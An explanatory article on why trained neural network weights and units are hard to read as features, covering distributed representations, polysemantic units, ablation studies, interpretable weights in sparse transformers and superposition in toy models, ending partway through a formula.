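# Why the learned weights of a neural network are distributed and hard to read as features, and how training choices shape them

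## What would it mean for a weight or a unit to stand for something?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. Such networks classify photographs, translate text and predict exam results. What a network has learned is stored in those numbers, but a person who looks at them will usually find none that stands for something recognisable, such as "cat" or "past tense". To explain why, we need some idea of what the numbers do and what it would take for one of them to stand for something.

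### Units, weights and training

The building block of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the unit's activation. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters.

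Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input variables, such as pixel values or exam grades, each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. The units between the first and last layers are called hidden units. Smolensky (1988) points out in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that nobody specifies what values the hidden units should take, even during training.

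A network with two input variables, two hidden units and one output is small enough to write out in full:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose x₁ and x₂ can each be 0 or 1, and the output y should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with hand-chosen weights can compute this using h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. The hidden units are easy to read: h₂, for example, is active only when both inputs are 1. The weights are harder to read. The weight from x₁ into h₂ is +1, which looks like a positive influence, but when both inputs are 1 it lowers the output from 2 to 0, because y subtracts 2h₂. When x₂ is 0, deleting this weight changes nothing. A different set of weights gives the same outputs: h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂. In this version, neither hidden unit is active when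 both inputs are 1.

In practice nobody picks the weights. Training starts from random values and reduces a loss function, which measures the error on a set of examples. For numerical predictions the usual choice is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and true values. The standard method is gradient descent. For every parameter w, the computer works out how the loss L would change if w rose slightly, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

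w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many times over. The rule refers to the error and to nothing else, so it has no term that favours weights with a meaning.

Low error on the training examples does not by itself show that a network has learned anything useful for new cases, because networks can fit even random noise perfectly, as Freiesleben (2023) notes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. Researchers therefore keep part of the data out of training and use the error on it, called the test error, to estimate how the model will do on new data.

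### Readable and unreadable parameters

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) fit two models to the same records from Portuguese schools to predict students' mathematics grades. The records give each student's grades in Portuguese and mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 20, and 30 other variables such as age and parents' education. There are 395 mathematics records, according to an earlier version of the paper by Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022).

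The simpler model is a straight line:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, and the model predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with that average. The 0.77 means that each further point in Portuguese goes with about three quarters of a point more in mathematics, so the prediction for a student with 16 in Portuguese is 13.1. The 95% confidence interval is 10.05 to 10.88 for the 10.46 and 0.63 to 0.91 for the 0.77. If the model's assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in 95 of 100 repeated samples. An educator can learn from these numbers that the two skills go together, how strongly, and how certain that estimate is, but not whether one causes the other.

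The second model is a three-layer network that takes in all 31 other variables:

prediction = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

x is the list of input variables, each W is a grid of weights and each b is a list of biases. W₁ and W₂ each have 31 rows and 31 columns, so together they hold 1,922 weights, almost five for every student in the data. The network's test error is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the straight line. The square roots of these errors give a typical miss of about three grade points for the network and four for the line. But nobody can say what any of the network's weights means. As in the toy network above, a weight may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the others.

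The comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because the straight line uses one input variable and the network uses 31. Freiesleben and colleagues report a fairer comparison in a footnote, where a linear model with more inputs reaches 12.4. About half of the improvement thus comes from the extra information and about half from the network's ability to capture more complicated relationships. The larger linear model still has readable coefficients, so requiring readability in this case worsens the result from 8.9 to 12.4.

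Freiesleben and colleagues call a model elementwise representational if all its variables, relations and parameters represent something in the phenomenon. The network lacks this property. Their example of a model that has it is Newton's account of the Earth and the Moon, in which the parameters are the two masses and the gravitational constant, and the equation describes the attraction between the bodies. Models get this property by design. A scientist who finds an element without a meaning in such a model either interprets it or removes it, but gradient descent includes no such step.

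The definition is less strict than it may sound, since an element may owe its meaning to the rest of the model. Without the subtraction of 12.55, the constant in the grades model becomes 0.80 and stands for the predicted grade of a student with zero in Portuguese. If more input variables join the regression, the slope comes to mean what the Portuguese grade adds after adjustment for the others. In another respect the definition is stricter than most science. Even the straight line has a noise term, a placeholder for all the variation that the Portuguese grade does not account for, and this term represents nothing in particular. What sets the network apart is that one can know every other number in it and still be unable to say what a given weight is about. (Whether the network as a whole represents anything about students is a separate matter, on which philosophers of science disagree.)

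### What counts as a feature

The word "feature" causes confusion here because it has two meanings. In statistics and much of machine learning, it means an input variable, and when Freiesleben and colleagues write that their network uses all available features, they mean the columns of the table. Freiesleben, writing alone, also uses the word for properties a network might pick up from its input, such as shoelaces or the texture of knitwear in a network that tells sweaters from shoes. The data have no column for shoelaces, so if the network registers them at all, it does so in the activations of its hidden units, which change with every picture.

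The weights behind those activations stay fixed once training ends. Suppose strong connections run from units that respond to thin curved lines into a unit that responds to laces. Those connections exist whether or not a shoe is in view, and someone may want to call them a parametric feature, meaning a feature that belongs to the learned weights rather than one measured directly in the data. It is clearer to call the data columns "input variables" and to keep "feature" for a property of the input that some part of the trained network supposedly stands for.

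### Two tests

Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. The part must become active when the network meets instances of the property, and removing or changing the part must remove or alter the property's role in the prediction. For example, a part would represent addition if it were active whenever the network added, and if removing it made the network fail at sums it could do before. Researchers call this removal an ablation and usually do it by setting the part to zero.

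Each condition is too weak alone. Suppose every basketball in a set of photographs is orange and nothing else is. A unit that responds to orange will respond to every basketball, and only further evidence can show whether it tracks the color or the object. A unit that does carry information about basketballs may still have no effect on the output. The removal test can show that a part affects the output, but not that it represents the property in question. Taking the battery out of a calculator stops it from adding, but the battery does not represent addition. If removing a unit changes nothing, the unit may still represent the property, because another unit may represent it too and make up for the loss.

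Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use "represents" in looser and stricter senses, which Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review in *Use and usability*. In the loosest sense, which is fairly common in machine learning, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a usable format. Researchers often check the format by training a simple linear model to read the property off the activations. The strictest sense requires the system to use the information. Baker and colleagues do not rank these senses, since each suits some kinds of research. But showing that a unit stands for something in the network's own working requires evidence that the network uses the information, which a successful linear readout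 does not provide.

Some philosophers add that a representation must be able to be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists possible misrepresentation as a condition alongside information and use. Baker and colleagues illustrate the reason with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches to the wrong side although their visual system carries exactly as much information as before. Correlation alone gives no grounds for calling this an error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the condition, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's behaviour by itself. The dispute matters little for weights and units, because the first two conditions are already hard for them to meet.

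The removal test applies directly to a single weight, since one can set a weight to zero as easily as a unit. But a weight is never "active", because it has the same value on every input. The nearest equivalent is the signal that passes through it, which is the weight multiplied by the sending unit's activation, and this depends on what that unit responds to. A claim about what a weight stands for therefore nearly always depends on a prior claim about the units at its two ends.

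### Distributed representation

Under these tests, the part can be a single unit, a group of units, or a pattern of activity across a whole layer. Researchers were arguing for patterns in the 1980s. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a scheme local if it gives each entity its own unit. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity, and each unit is part of many such patterns. Each weight also helps to store many patterns, so "it is impossible to point to a particular place" where one memory is stored.

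According to Hinton and colleagues, a network stores a new item by changing a very large number of weights slightly. The changes all help the new pattern, so their effects add up, but for unrelated patterns some help and some hurt, so they mostly cancel. Similar patterns shift with the new one, which the researchers considered an advantage. For example, if a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it also becomes somewhat more likely to infer that gorillas do, provided the patterns for the two apes overlap. The changed weights then hold knowledge about both animals.

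They also argued from efficiency. A unit that responds to anything within a broad zone locates a point only roughly, but many units with overlapping zones can together locate it precisely. For a property that varies along k dimensions, with n units whose zones have radius r, the accuracy is proportional to n · rᵏ⁻¹. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times more accurate. The scheme fails when too many things are present at once, because the activity no longer shows which combination of them produced it. Superposition, described in later work as the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, similarly depends on few features being active at once.

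In a small simulation, Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 three-letter words to meanings, each a random selection from 30 meaning units, through a middle layer of 20 units. The middle layer had exactly enough units to give each word its own, but the trained network spread each word over many of them. After long training it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. By the two tests, a middle unit was active for many words but essential to none, since removing one typically made several words only slightly less reliable. In 10,000 trials with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word.

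In a second experiment, the researchers added random noise to the connections of the middle layer, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. They then retrained the network with a few of the words left out. Performance on the omitted words also recovered substantially, even though words and meanings were paired at random, so the retrained pairings carried no information about the omitted ones. The researchers' explanation is that every weight helps to encode the retrained words, so retraining removes noise from every weight, including the noise that was harming the omitted words. This would not have happened with one unit per word. The network was tiny and artificial, but the result is a direct demonstration that a single weight can help encode many items at once.

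Smolensky made the idea into a general hypothesis about cognition. He rejected the view that each unit has a meaning like that of a word. He argued that single units perform such simple operations that a network of word-like units could do little more than pass activation between associated concepts, which is not enough to answer questions or judge grammar. He concluded that concepts must instead be complex patterns over many units. If so, the system can be described completely and exactly only in terms of its units and weights, and any description in everyday concepts will be approximate or partial. He thought a serious empirical assessment of the hypothesis was probably at least a decade away.

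A distributed representation can still be meaningful. Smolensky discusses a model of English past tenses by Rumelhart and McClelland in which the verb "go" is a large pattern over fine-grained properties of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Each property is definite, and the designers chose them from existing linguistic theory. Nobody chooses the properties that hidden units respond to. A hidden unit may respond reliably to an equally definite property that nobody has a word for. Either test can begin only once someone has named a candidate, so a search that starts from words like "cat" would miss that property.

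## Does any single unit or weight stand for one property of the input?

Some single units come close to standing for one property, and researchers have documented a few of them well. Many others respond to several unrelated properties or share one property with other units. A single weight in an ordinary network almost never stands for one property. Freiesleben's two conditions are useful for judging each case. We can test whether the part is active when the property is present, and whether the property loses its role in the output when we remove the part.

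### A unit for cats, cars and perhaps bees

The standard example of a unit with several meanings is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), a network that classifies photographs. GoogLeNet is convolutional, which means that each unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. A unit therefore produces a map of activations, with one value for each position.

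*Feature Visualization* (2017) examines unit 55 by keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the pixels of a random image, step by step, to raise the unit's activation. An extra term rewards differences between images, so that the runs do not all end in the same picture. For this unit, they produced cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues list cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs for the same unit. They reject the idea that it responds to something cats and cars have in common, because the images contain specific details such as whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Freiesleben and colleagues show three images for the unit and interpret them as cat heads, car bodies and bees.

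Neither of the earlier descriptions mentions bees. In all three, the unit responds to more than one kind of thing, but the list depends on which images researchers generate and who looks at them. The unit seems to pass the activation test for both cats and cars, so a later layer cannot distinguish cats from cars by this unit's activation alone. None of these descriptions includes a removal test.

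Other units behave like unit 55. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that hidden units in the later layers of another image network tend to respond to a variety of concepts, and one of the paper's generated images is a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, units that react to several unrelated concepts start to appear in GoogLeNet one layer before unit 55's. In unit 55's own layer, many units react to multiple concepts, though those concepts usually still look alike. A unit that responds to several unrelated properties is usually called polysemantic.

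### Are single units better than random mixtures?

If single units are often hard to interpret, they may not be worth singling out. The alternative is to look at directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared single units with random directions, which are random weighted combinations of units. For each unit or direction, the researchers took images the network had not trained on, picked those that activated it most strongly, and judged by eye what they had in common. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Random directions also looked as meaningful as single units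 in AlexNet, a larger network for photographs. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units.

The comparison was weak because it used no score and relied on a few top images per direction. Because there are only ten digits, the top images in almost any list will share some stroke.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual impression with a measurement. They assembled a set of images in which people had marked where each of about 1,200 concepts appears, including objects, parts, materials and colors. For each unit they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and then compared this region with the region for each concept:

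score = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04, and measured a layer by how many different concepts had a detector. Next they rotated the axes of a layer with 256 units in a version of AlexNet that recognises places. A rotation replaces the 256 activations with 256 mixtures of them and loses no information, because it can be reversed exactly. The count fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller falls. It should have stayed about the same if meaningful directions were equally common everywhere. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) adds that, for most concepts, the best single unit matches the concept better than the best mixture after a random rotation.

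This is good evidence that units are special directions, at least in image networks. It also shows that a network can perform well without readable units, because the rotated layer supports exactly the same classifications if the next layer first undoes the rotation. *Feature Visualization* reconciles the two findings by reporting that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do.

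Freiesleben objects that the threshold of 0.04 for matching a unit to a concept is very low, and that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.3. Two regions of equal size can pass the threshold while sharing less than 8% of their area. The scores are low partly because of the scoring method. A unit's region covers only about 0.5% of all positions, so a concept that fills 5% of the picture area can score at most about 0.1, even if the unit never responds to anything else. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

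Network Dissection is an improved activation test, but it does not show that units and properties match one to one. Bau and colleagues kept only the best label for each unit, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars could count as a cat detector. Many units can also share a label, and Freiesleben notes that up to 37 units in one network match "airplane". Network Dissection also does not include a removal test.

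### Removing units one at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ran removal tests on three image classifiers. They first measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of images:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and m₂ its average on all the others. A unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 has a selectivity of 0.8. If such units carried the network's knowledge of their class, removing them should do more harm than removing units with no clear preference.

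Morcos and colleagues found that removing more selective units did not do more damage to a network. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In a network for small color photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. They also compared 200 networks of the same design and found that the five that did best on new images coped better with the loss of units than the five that did worst. They concluded that good performance may not require selective units.

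These results depend on measuring damage over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the removals in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and measured accuracy on each class separately. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places, one unit responds to beds. Removing it lowers overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowers accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy changes little because a 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers it by just 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowers accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduces it on fountains and hot springs.

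For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. That figure somewhat overstates the effect, since it takes the worst result out of 365 classes for every unit, and some of those will be bad by chance. But chance would not explain why removing the bed unit did the most damage to bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier result that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of the overall damage from removing it, but they showed that it does predict the damage to the worst-hit class.

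The bed unit largely passes both tests, because it is active on beds and removing it makes the network worse at scenes that contain beds. It is a poor candidate for a "bedroom" unit, because it serves several classes and each of those classes also depends on other units. When Zhou and colleagues successively removed the most important units for a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five units and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference. A class therefore depends on a small group of units, more than one but far fewer than the whole layer. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) similarly describes units as dividing the recognition of a scene into the visual concepts that matter for it.

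Freiesleben finds the removal results unconvincing. He puts the average loss to a class at around 8%, with 50% as an extreme case, and expects that removing all 37 airplane units would only slightly impair the recognition of airplanes. Nobody in these studies tested that prediction. The results of removing ten units at a time give some reason to doubt it, but they don't refute it, because Zhou and colleagues chose those units for the damage their removal caused, not for matching a concept.

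A practical problem with the removal test is also that its result depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero, and they used zero throughout.

### The best cases for single units

Researchers agree most about units that detect edges. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this finding to Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 visualisations of AlexNet, in which early layers detected edges and deeper ones responded to more complex patterns. Edges are also an easy case, because first-layer units receive pixels directly, so one can display their weights as a small picture and see the edge.

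Olah and colleagues make the most detailed case that a single unit deeper in a network can stand for one property. They studied units in GoogLeNet that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Images generated to activate these units contain curves, as do the photographs that activate them most. Artificial curves activate them at the expected angle, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly. As a picture is rotated, one unit's activation fades and the unit for the next angle takes over. The incoming weights show how the units detect curves, and the units that receive their signal respond to shapes such as circles and spirals. When the researchers set the weights by hand, based on their understanding of how the units work, the result behaved much like the original.

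Olah and colleagues applied similar methods to units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a contrast that helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. No one had been looking for this property, and they had to invent a name for it ("high-low frequency detectors"), so at least some properties without an everyday word are simple once someone has found them. After thousands of hours of such work, they believe that units, or in some cases other directions, are typically understandable, though they present their general claims as deliberately speculative.

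Freiesleben replies that generated images are poor evidence. They vary with the starting image, the random seed and the exact objective, and they look so unnatural that people can see what they expect in them. Above all, they do not show how a unit affects the prediction. He asks whether the network gets worse at recognising cats when the cat-head unit is missing, and says he would accept the claim if shown a network in which units match human concepts and removing a unit destroys its concept's role.

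The reply works well against unit 55 and against any label based on a few striking images. It works less well against the curve units, because generated images are only one of seven lines of evidence for them. Two of the others concern how later units use the signal and whether a hand-built copy works, though none of the seven comes from removing the units. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction and regard polysemantic units as a major obstacle to their own programme.

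The best-known case outside images is the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, but one unit took clearly different values after positive and negative film reviews. A cut-off on that unit classified 92.30% of them correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit's value and had the network generate reviews, it wrote positive ones at +1 and negative ones at −1, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences.

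This is about as strong as evidence for a single unit gets, because the unit tracks the property and changing it alters the output as expected. But Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that a sentiment classifier performs almost as well without this unit, and may even improve. A classifier that used 100 random units did better than one that used only the sentiment neuron. The network therefore holds information about sentiment in many places, one of which is unusually easy to read. This is compatible with Radford and colleagues' finding that the unit influences what the network writes.

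### Units in today's language models

In later language models, the best candidate for representing sentiment is a direction in the activations rather than a single unit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of models and tasks, and that intervening on it changes the models' behaviour. Researchers have therefore moved from studying units to searching for directions, especially with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

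Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this move away from single units may have been too hasty. They found that the units in the models' ordinary layers are as sparse a basis as the directions from sparse autoencoders. Roughly, this means that explaining an output in terms of the model's own units need not involve more parts. They then used gradients to trace which units contribute to a given output.

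The finding makes units more useful for analysis, but a unit can still have more than one meaning. The same unit may be among the few that matter for each of two unrelated behaviours, just as unit 55 may help with both cats and cars. In their survey, Barez and colleagues still count polysemanticity among the foundations of the field.

### Why one weight cannot be read alone

Calculus shows why weights are harder to read than units. Take a weight w from one unit to another in a network of ReLU units. The effect of a small change in w on the output y is a product of three numbers:

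∂y/∂w = a · g · s

Here a is the activation of the sending unit, g is 1 if the receiving unit is active and 0 if it is not, and s is the rate at which the output changes with the receiving unit's activation. a depends on all the weights in earlier layers, g also depends on the other weights into the receiving unit, and s depends on the weights in later layers. The effect of the weight w therefore depends on many other weights as well as on w itself.

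This explains why the positive weight from x₁ into h₂ in the earlier small network lowers the output when both inputs are 1. In that case, a and g are both 1, but s is −2. When both inputs are 0, a and g are both 0, so a small change in the weight has no effect.

Even the size of a weight means little. If we multiply all of h₂'s incoming weights and its bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network still computes exactly the same outputs.

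A weight is easier to read once we know what the units at both ends respond to. Olah and colleagues looked at the five-by-five grids of weights that connect early, cruder curve units to later ones. The large positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, and the weights from units for the opposite angle are negative. A positive weight therefore means roughly that a bit of curve at that position is evidence for the whole curve. The researchers do not understand the role of many smaller weights, and the numbers they display are products of weights from two successive steps, with one nonlinearity left out.

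The method fails when the units are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected units have five meanings each, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. In the same network, a unit for cars feeds into a layer where the car signal is spread over units that mainly respond to dogs, so a strong weight from the car unit to a dog unit does not mean that cars are evidence for dogs.

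### When does a single weight matter?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask when a weight matters rather than what it means. They studied four small language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Two are sparse, meaning that training forced about 98% or 99% of their weights to zero. One of the sparse models was trained on Python code and the other on simple English stories. The third model is dense, meaning that its weights were not forced to zero, and has the same design and training stories as the sparse story model. The fourth, Pythia-70m, is also dense and was trained on a large general collection of text.

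The researchers first ablate a single weight by setting it to zero. They run the model on a body of text with and without this change, and measure how much the predicted probabilities differ at each position. They keep the positions that account for 90% of the total difference. A separate large language model receives these positions, with eight tokens of context on each side, and makes 100 attempts to describe what they have in common. Each description is a short program that returns yes or no for any position in a text.

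To test a description, the researchers remove the weight everywhere and put it back only where the description applies. They then do the reverse and put it back only where the description does not apply. Two scores compare the resulting losses:

recovery = 1 − (L_yes − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_no − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

L₀ is the loss of the intact model, and L_removed is the loss without the weight. L_yes is the loss with the weight restored only where the description applies, and L_no is the loss with it restored only where the description does not apply. Suppose L₀ is 2.000 and L_removed is 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only at the other positions lowers the loss to 2.008, the inverse score is 0.2.

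A good description has high recovery and a low inverse, so the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus inverse. The score here is 0.8, and a weight passes at 0.75 or above. The description may apply to at most half of all positions, because one that applied everywhere would get a perfect score without describing anything. A random description covering half of the text would score only about 0.5.

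One weight in the Python model is successfully described by the condition that the current token is "import" or "from", the two words Python programs use to load other code. Recovery is 100% and the inverse is 0%, so the weight matters at these words and practically nowhere else.

With 100 attempts per weight, some descriptions will fit the original text by luck. The researchers therefore tested each winning description on text they had not used to write or choose it. For the strictest measure, they used ten further slices of text and counted a weight only if its average score passed and was reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

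| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to samples of nonzero weights. Pythia-70m seems to have a fair number of readable weights on the original text, but nearly all of them fail the strictest check. In the sparse models, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from one slice of text to another, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m. So almost no individual weights in ordinary dense models stand for one property of the input, and even in the sparse models most nonzero weights don't.

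The size of the gap is hard to interpret because weights in the dense models also have smaller effects. Among the sparse models' weights that changed the loss by at least 0.0001, about a quarter passed the strictest test. The dense models had very few weights with effects that large, and the Pythia-70m sample had none. A dense weight may fail because it has no describable role or because its effect is too small to measure well. Small effects would be expected if many weights contribute to each function, but the test cannot distinguish between these two explanations for failure.

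The rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. They differed by up to about 30 percentage points between four such models, although the order of the four tested networks stayed the same. The descriptions are also limited to simple patterns in nearby tokens. One weight in the Python model helps prevent a closing quotation mark while quoted text is still open. Its best description scored −0.98 when it could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when it could also refer to earlier ones. A weight that matters whenever the text is about a person would probably fail, so richer descriptions might raise the rates.

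The more basic limitation, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge, is that the test shows when a weight matters but not what it does. A weight that matters at the word "import" might help recognise that word, raise the probability of what usually follows it, or suppress a wrong guess. Of the two tests, the study uses only the removal test, and it records where removing a weight does harm. It has no separate activation test because a weight has the same value on every input. The study also covers only small models and text similar to their training data.

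The study does show that a unit's weights can reveal things that its activations don't. One unit in the sparse story model is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", so anyone looking only at its activations would call it a speech-verb detector. It has 86 nonzero incoming weights. Of the 20 with the strongest effects, six raise its activation on speech verbs, three lower it on verbs of thinking such as "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. The others deal with words such as "would" and "as". Some of these descriptions fall below the passing score, and the other 66 weights had effects too small to analyse. Even a unit that seems to have one meaning may thus depend on weights with several functions.

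Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention rare exceptions among the weights of dense models and cite work by Yu and colleagues (2024) on a "super weight" in large language models. But a weight can have a large effect on the output without representing any one property. Removing it may disable something that many outputs need, as removing the battery from a calculator would.

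## Why does training spread one property over many units?

A layer can store a property as a direction that spans several units, each of which also responds to other properties. Training can produce such directions for at least four reasons. The layer may have more features than dimensions. Several features may have started on the same unit by chance. The layer may work equally well whichever way its features point, so nothing lines them up with the units. Some training methods also lower the loss for networks that store the same feature in several places. More than one of these reasons may apply to the same layer, but each should lead to different results when researchers widen the layer, rotate its activations or change the training method.

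### More features than dimensions

The best-studied explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show it in full. The input is a list f of artificial features, as if someone had already found the properties that matter and measured each one. The network compresses this list into a shorter list of hidden values h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

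h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights with one column for each feature, and the column wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped. To read feature i, the network therefore multiplies h by wᵢ entry by entry, adds up the products and a bias, and applies the ReLU. Training reduces the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f′ᵢ)²

summed over features and inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which stands for how much a real network would gain from knowing it. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

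When a network has five features to store in two hidden values, the number it stores depends on how often each feature is absent. When every feature is always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, however rare the features are.

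The loss explains the difference. For the network without the ReLU, it is roughly

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out. The second is the loss from interference, which arises because an active feature i changes the reading for feature j by the overlap wⱼ·wᵢ. Without a ReLU, representing an extra feature always adds at least as much loss through interference as it removes. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds no loss as long as only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets the negative false reading to zero. A slightly negative bias also removes the false readings from small positive overlaps, although it shrinks the correct readings too. The remaining loss comes mainly from inputs with several active features, which are uncommon when features are sparse.

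### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two independent features, each either 0 or 1, share the single hidden value h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If each feature is active 5% of the time, the possible inputs are:

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Reading of f₁ and f₂ | Share of inputs |
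|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 90.25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 4.75% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 4.75% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 (wrong) | 0.25% |

The readings are wrong only when the features collide, on 0.25% of inputs. If each feature is active with probability p, the share of its variance that the ReLU readout recovers is

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 94.7% at p = 0.05 and 99.0% at p = 0.01, and it approaches 100% as the features get rarer. A linear readout, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another, does much worse. Its best possible R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h:

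R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

Half of the variation in h comes from f₂, no matter how rare both features are, because the probability cancels out. A linear readout cannot filter out this variation, so a poor linear readout is weak evidence that a network lacks a feature.

Sharing also gives a lower error than storing f₁ perfectly and always guessing 0 for f₂, which has an average squared error of p, or 0.05 here. Sharing gets both features wrong on a fraction p² of inputs, so its error is 2p², or 0.005, which is lower whenever p is below one half. A better guess for f₂ is its average value, which reduces the error of not sharing to p(1 − p). Sharing then has the lower error only when p is below one third, but that still includes any feature one would call sparse.

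Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Each network used its single dimension to store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, so a small change in how common or useful a feature is can change how the network stores it.

Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a layer each feature gets:

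Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

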